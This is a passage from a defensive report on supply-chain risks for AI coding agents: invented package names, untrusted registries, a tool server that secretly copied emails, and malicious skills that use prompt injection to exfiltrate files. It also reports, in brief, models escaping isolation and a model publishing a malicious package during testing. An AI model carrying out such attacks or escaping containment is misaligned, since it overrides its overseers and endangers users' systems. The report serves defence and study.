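0.04 × 25/2,282 ≈ 0.044%

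or about one in 2,300. If only one of the 25 packages was malicious, the risk is closer to one in 57,000. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

An attacker could improve the odds by picking names that models repeat often. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

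The list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. Churilov found no sign that this led to more registrations, but with so few names, the study could have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%.

These studies tested models answering questions, not agents. An agent can search the registry before it chooses, which should reduce the number of invented names. No comparable study seems to have measured how often current agents install packages with invented names.

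### Real packages from the wrong place

An agent may also install a harmful package by following a project's own instructions. Bagmar and Saraf built small Python projects whose documentation or settings contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name or the address of an untrusted registry. They then asked agents, using nine combinations of model and harness, to read the files and install everything the project needed.

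The agents corrected obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers" for "transformers", in nearly every run. They were less reliable with plausible variants, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core", and almost all the agents accepted untrusted registries. This is understandable, since a model has seen the correct spelling of a popular package many times, but an unfamiliar address doesn't look wrong. More than 5,500 GitHub projects instruct users to add another registry, mostly for good reasons.

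The harness made as much difference as the model. In one test, the model caught an untrusted registry in all 10 runs with one harness, but in only 9 of 30 without it. When the registry was on an outside server instead of the same machine, the result reversed, from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10. A company that tests a model in one product therefore learns little about how safely the model installs packages in another.

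### Tools and skills

Agents also need ways to reach other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common standard for this. A tool server describes its tools to the agent in plain language, and the agent sends it requests to use them. The shop's agent could use one server to look up parcels and another to send email. Some tool servers run on another company's machines, while others are packages that users install themselves.

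One of these packages, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through a service called Postmark, although Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as promised. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. About 1,500 people or machines downloaded the package each week. The shop's copied emails would have included customers' names, addresses and orders. Hidden copies are a normal feature of email, so a scanner looking for suspicious commands could easily have missed that line.

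A skill is a folder with instructions for an agent on how to do a task, written in a file called SKILL.md. Some skills also include scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and public registries soon offered tens of thousands of them. Skills generally run on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

A skill's written instructions can do harm without any malicious code. If they tell the agent to attach the computer's settings files to every error report, the agent will write the commands to do so itself. A language model receives the user's request and the skill's text together and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. An attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection. A tool server's descriptions can also contain one, and a scanner that examines only code won't detect it.

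The harm may also be spread over several files. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that supposedly diagnoses connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to collect a bundle of files, its settings add the user's cloud password file to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a server. Each step would be normal in an honest diagnostic tool.

### How many skills are malicious

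Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model for the parts written in plain language, and found 4,287 candidates. When they ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The registries removed all 157.

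The true number is probably higher. Each run lasted at most a minute, and when the researchers later reviewed a sample of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share applies to all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there were about 78 more malicious skills, bringing the total to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. If all of those hid attacks, the total would be about 4%, but many may have been harmless.

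Of the 632 flaws that the researchers labelled in the malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts. SKILL.md can contain ordinary commands to download and run a program as well as instructions meant to persuade the agent, and about a third of all the flaws were attacks through instructions.

Other counts are very different. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koi Security audited ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. The paper says Koi later raised the number to 824, but *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the larger count to another security company, Bitdefender. Wang and colleagues scanned seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand, though the registries had not yet confirmed them.

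| Count | Where | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Larger count, as *ASTELD* gives it | ClawHub | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, including ClawHub | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

The high figures reflect a single large campaign, known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, where publishing required only an account more than a week old. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used an old trick, telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The risk of picking a malicious skill at random from a large registry is therefore low, but it was much higher on ClawHub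 in early 2026.

Researchers can easily examine public skills, but hardly anyone else seems to comment on them. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026, and 77.86% had no stars or comments. The registry displays results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered.

Xiong and Zhang also compared the scanners with two human reviewers on a much smaller set of skills. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not just malware, so these figures don't measure the share of attacks the scanners caught.

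### Checking before the agent installs

The simplest defence is for the harness to look up each package in the registry before the agent installs it. Checking only that the package exists achieves little, because an invented name is dangerous only once somebody has registered it, and by then it passes the check. The check does keep unregistered names out of the project's files, where they could become dangerous if an attacker registered them later. A more useful check also considers the package's age, publisher and number of users. Bagmar and Saraf found that an automatic check of names, sources and versions stopped most of their attacks.

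Models often reproduce old version numbers from their training data. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested a check that rejects an out-of-date version and names the latest one. On 60 programming tasks, each run three times, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an out-of-date version in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. When YUL rejected a version this way, Claude switched to the latest one in 93% of cases and DeepSeek in 96%.

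Most of the failures involved GitHub Actions, the tools that run in a project's build pipeline. Both agents wrote old versions of these from memory in every run. Without these tasks, the rates fall to about 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek. An out-of-date version is also not necessarily vulnerable.

YUL's rule conflicts with the advice to wait a few days before installing a new release. On the morning of 24 March 2026, the rule would have rejected the safe version of LiteLLM, 1.82.6, and sent the agent to a malicious one. A better rule would suggest the newest version that has passed the waiting period.

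A list of approved packages gives stronger protection. If the agent can install only from the shop's own registry, and an engineer has approved everything in it, the agent can't install a package from an invented name or an untrusted address. The shop can treat skills and tool servers the same way, as long as it approves exact versions, because postmark-mcp was harmless in its early versions and became malicious later. However, somebody has to review each request, and an engineer who uses an agent to save time may soon approve everything.

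Isolation limits the damage when a bad component gets through. The shop can run the agent in an environment with no valuable keys and little internet access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping a log. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped through their package server before the Hugging Face breach. It also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed both the emails and an internet connection to work.

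SAFE-MCP, a group within OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group*, works on securing agents and is separate from SAFE, the proposed exchange for reports of AI security incidents. SAFE-MCP maintains a public catalogue of attacks on tool servers and the countermeasures for each. A developer can use the catalogue to decide what to test, but it won't show whether a particular tool server is malicious.

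### Agents as attackers and reviewers

Agents have also attacked the supply chain. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package during a security test, and that the package had run on 15 real systems. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulation. These cases came from tests, so they don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But a registry has to handle a malicious package the same way whether a criminal or an AI lab's model published it.

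The same abilities make agents useful reviewers. Bagmar and Saraf found that models that had installed a bad package often recognised the problem when asked about it afterwards. In one test, the agent caught vulnerable packages in 2 of 10 runs without an instruction to check versions, and in all 10 with one. But such instructions helped only with the kind of problem they mentioned.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that reviews skills using fixed rules and a language model. In a test with GPT-5.3-Codex, it caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught 70 and wrongly flagged 14. Removing GPT-5.3-Codex's final judgement raised the number of false alarms from 5 to 49.

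The tool flagged 620 skills on the seven public registries, and human reviewers judged 400 of them malicious. People can check 620 skills, but checking all 150,108 on the registries would be impossible. The researchers don't know how many malicious skills the tool missed, and an attacker can write text that misleads both the reviewing model and the agent that uses the skill.

Reviewing is still a much safer job for the shop to give an agent than installing. A reviewing agent needs no passwords and no permission to run what it reads. If it makes a mistake, the shop misses a warning, whereas an installing agent's mistake may expose every key on the machine.
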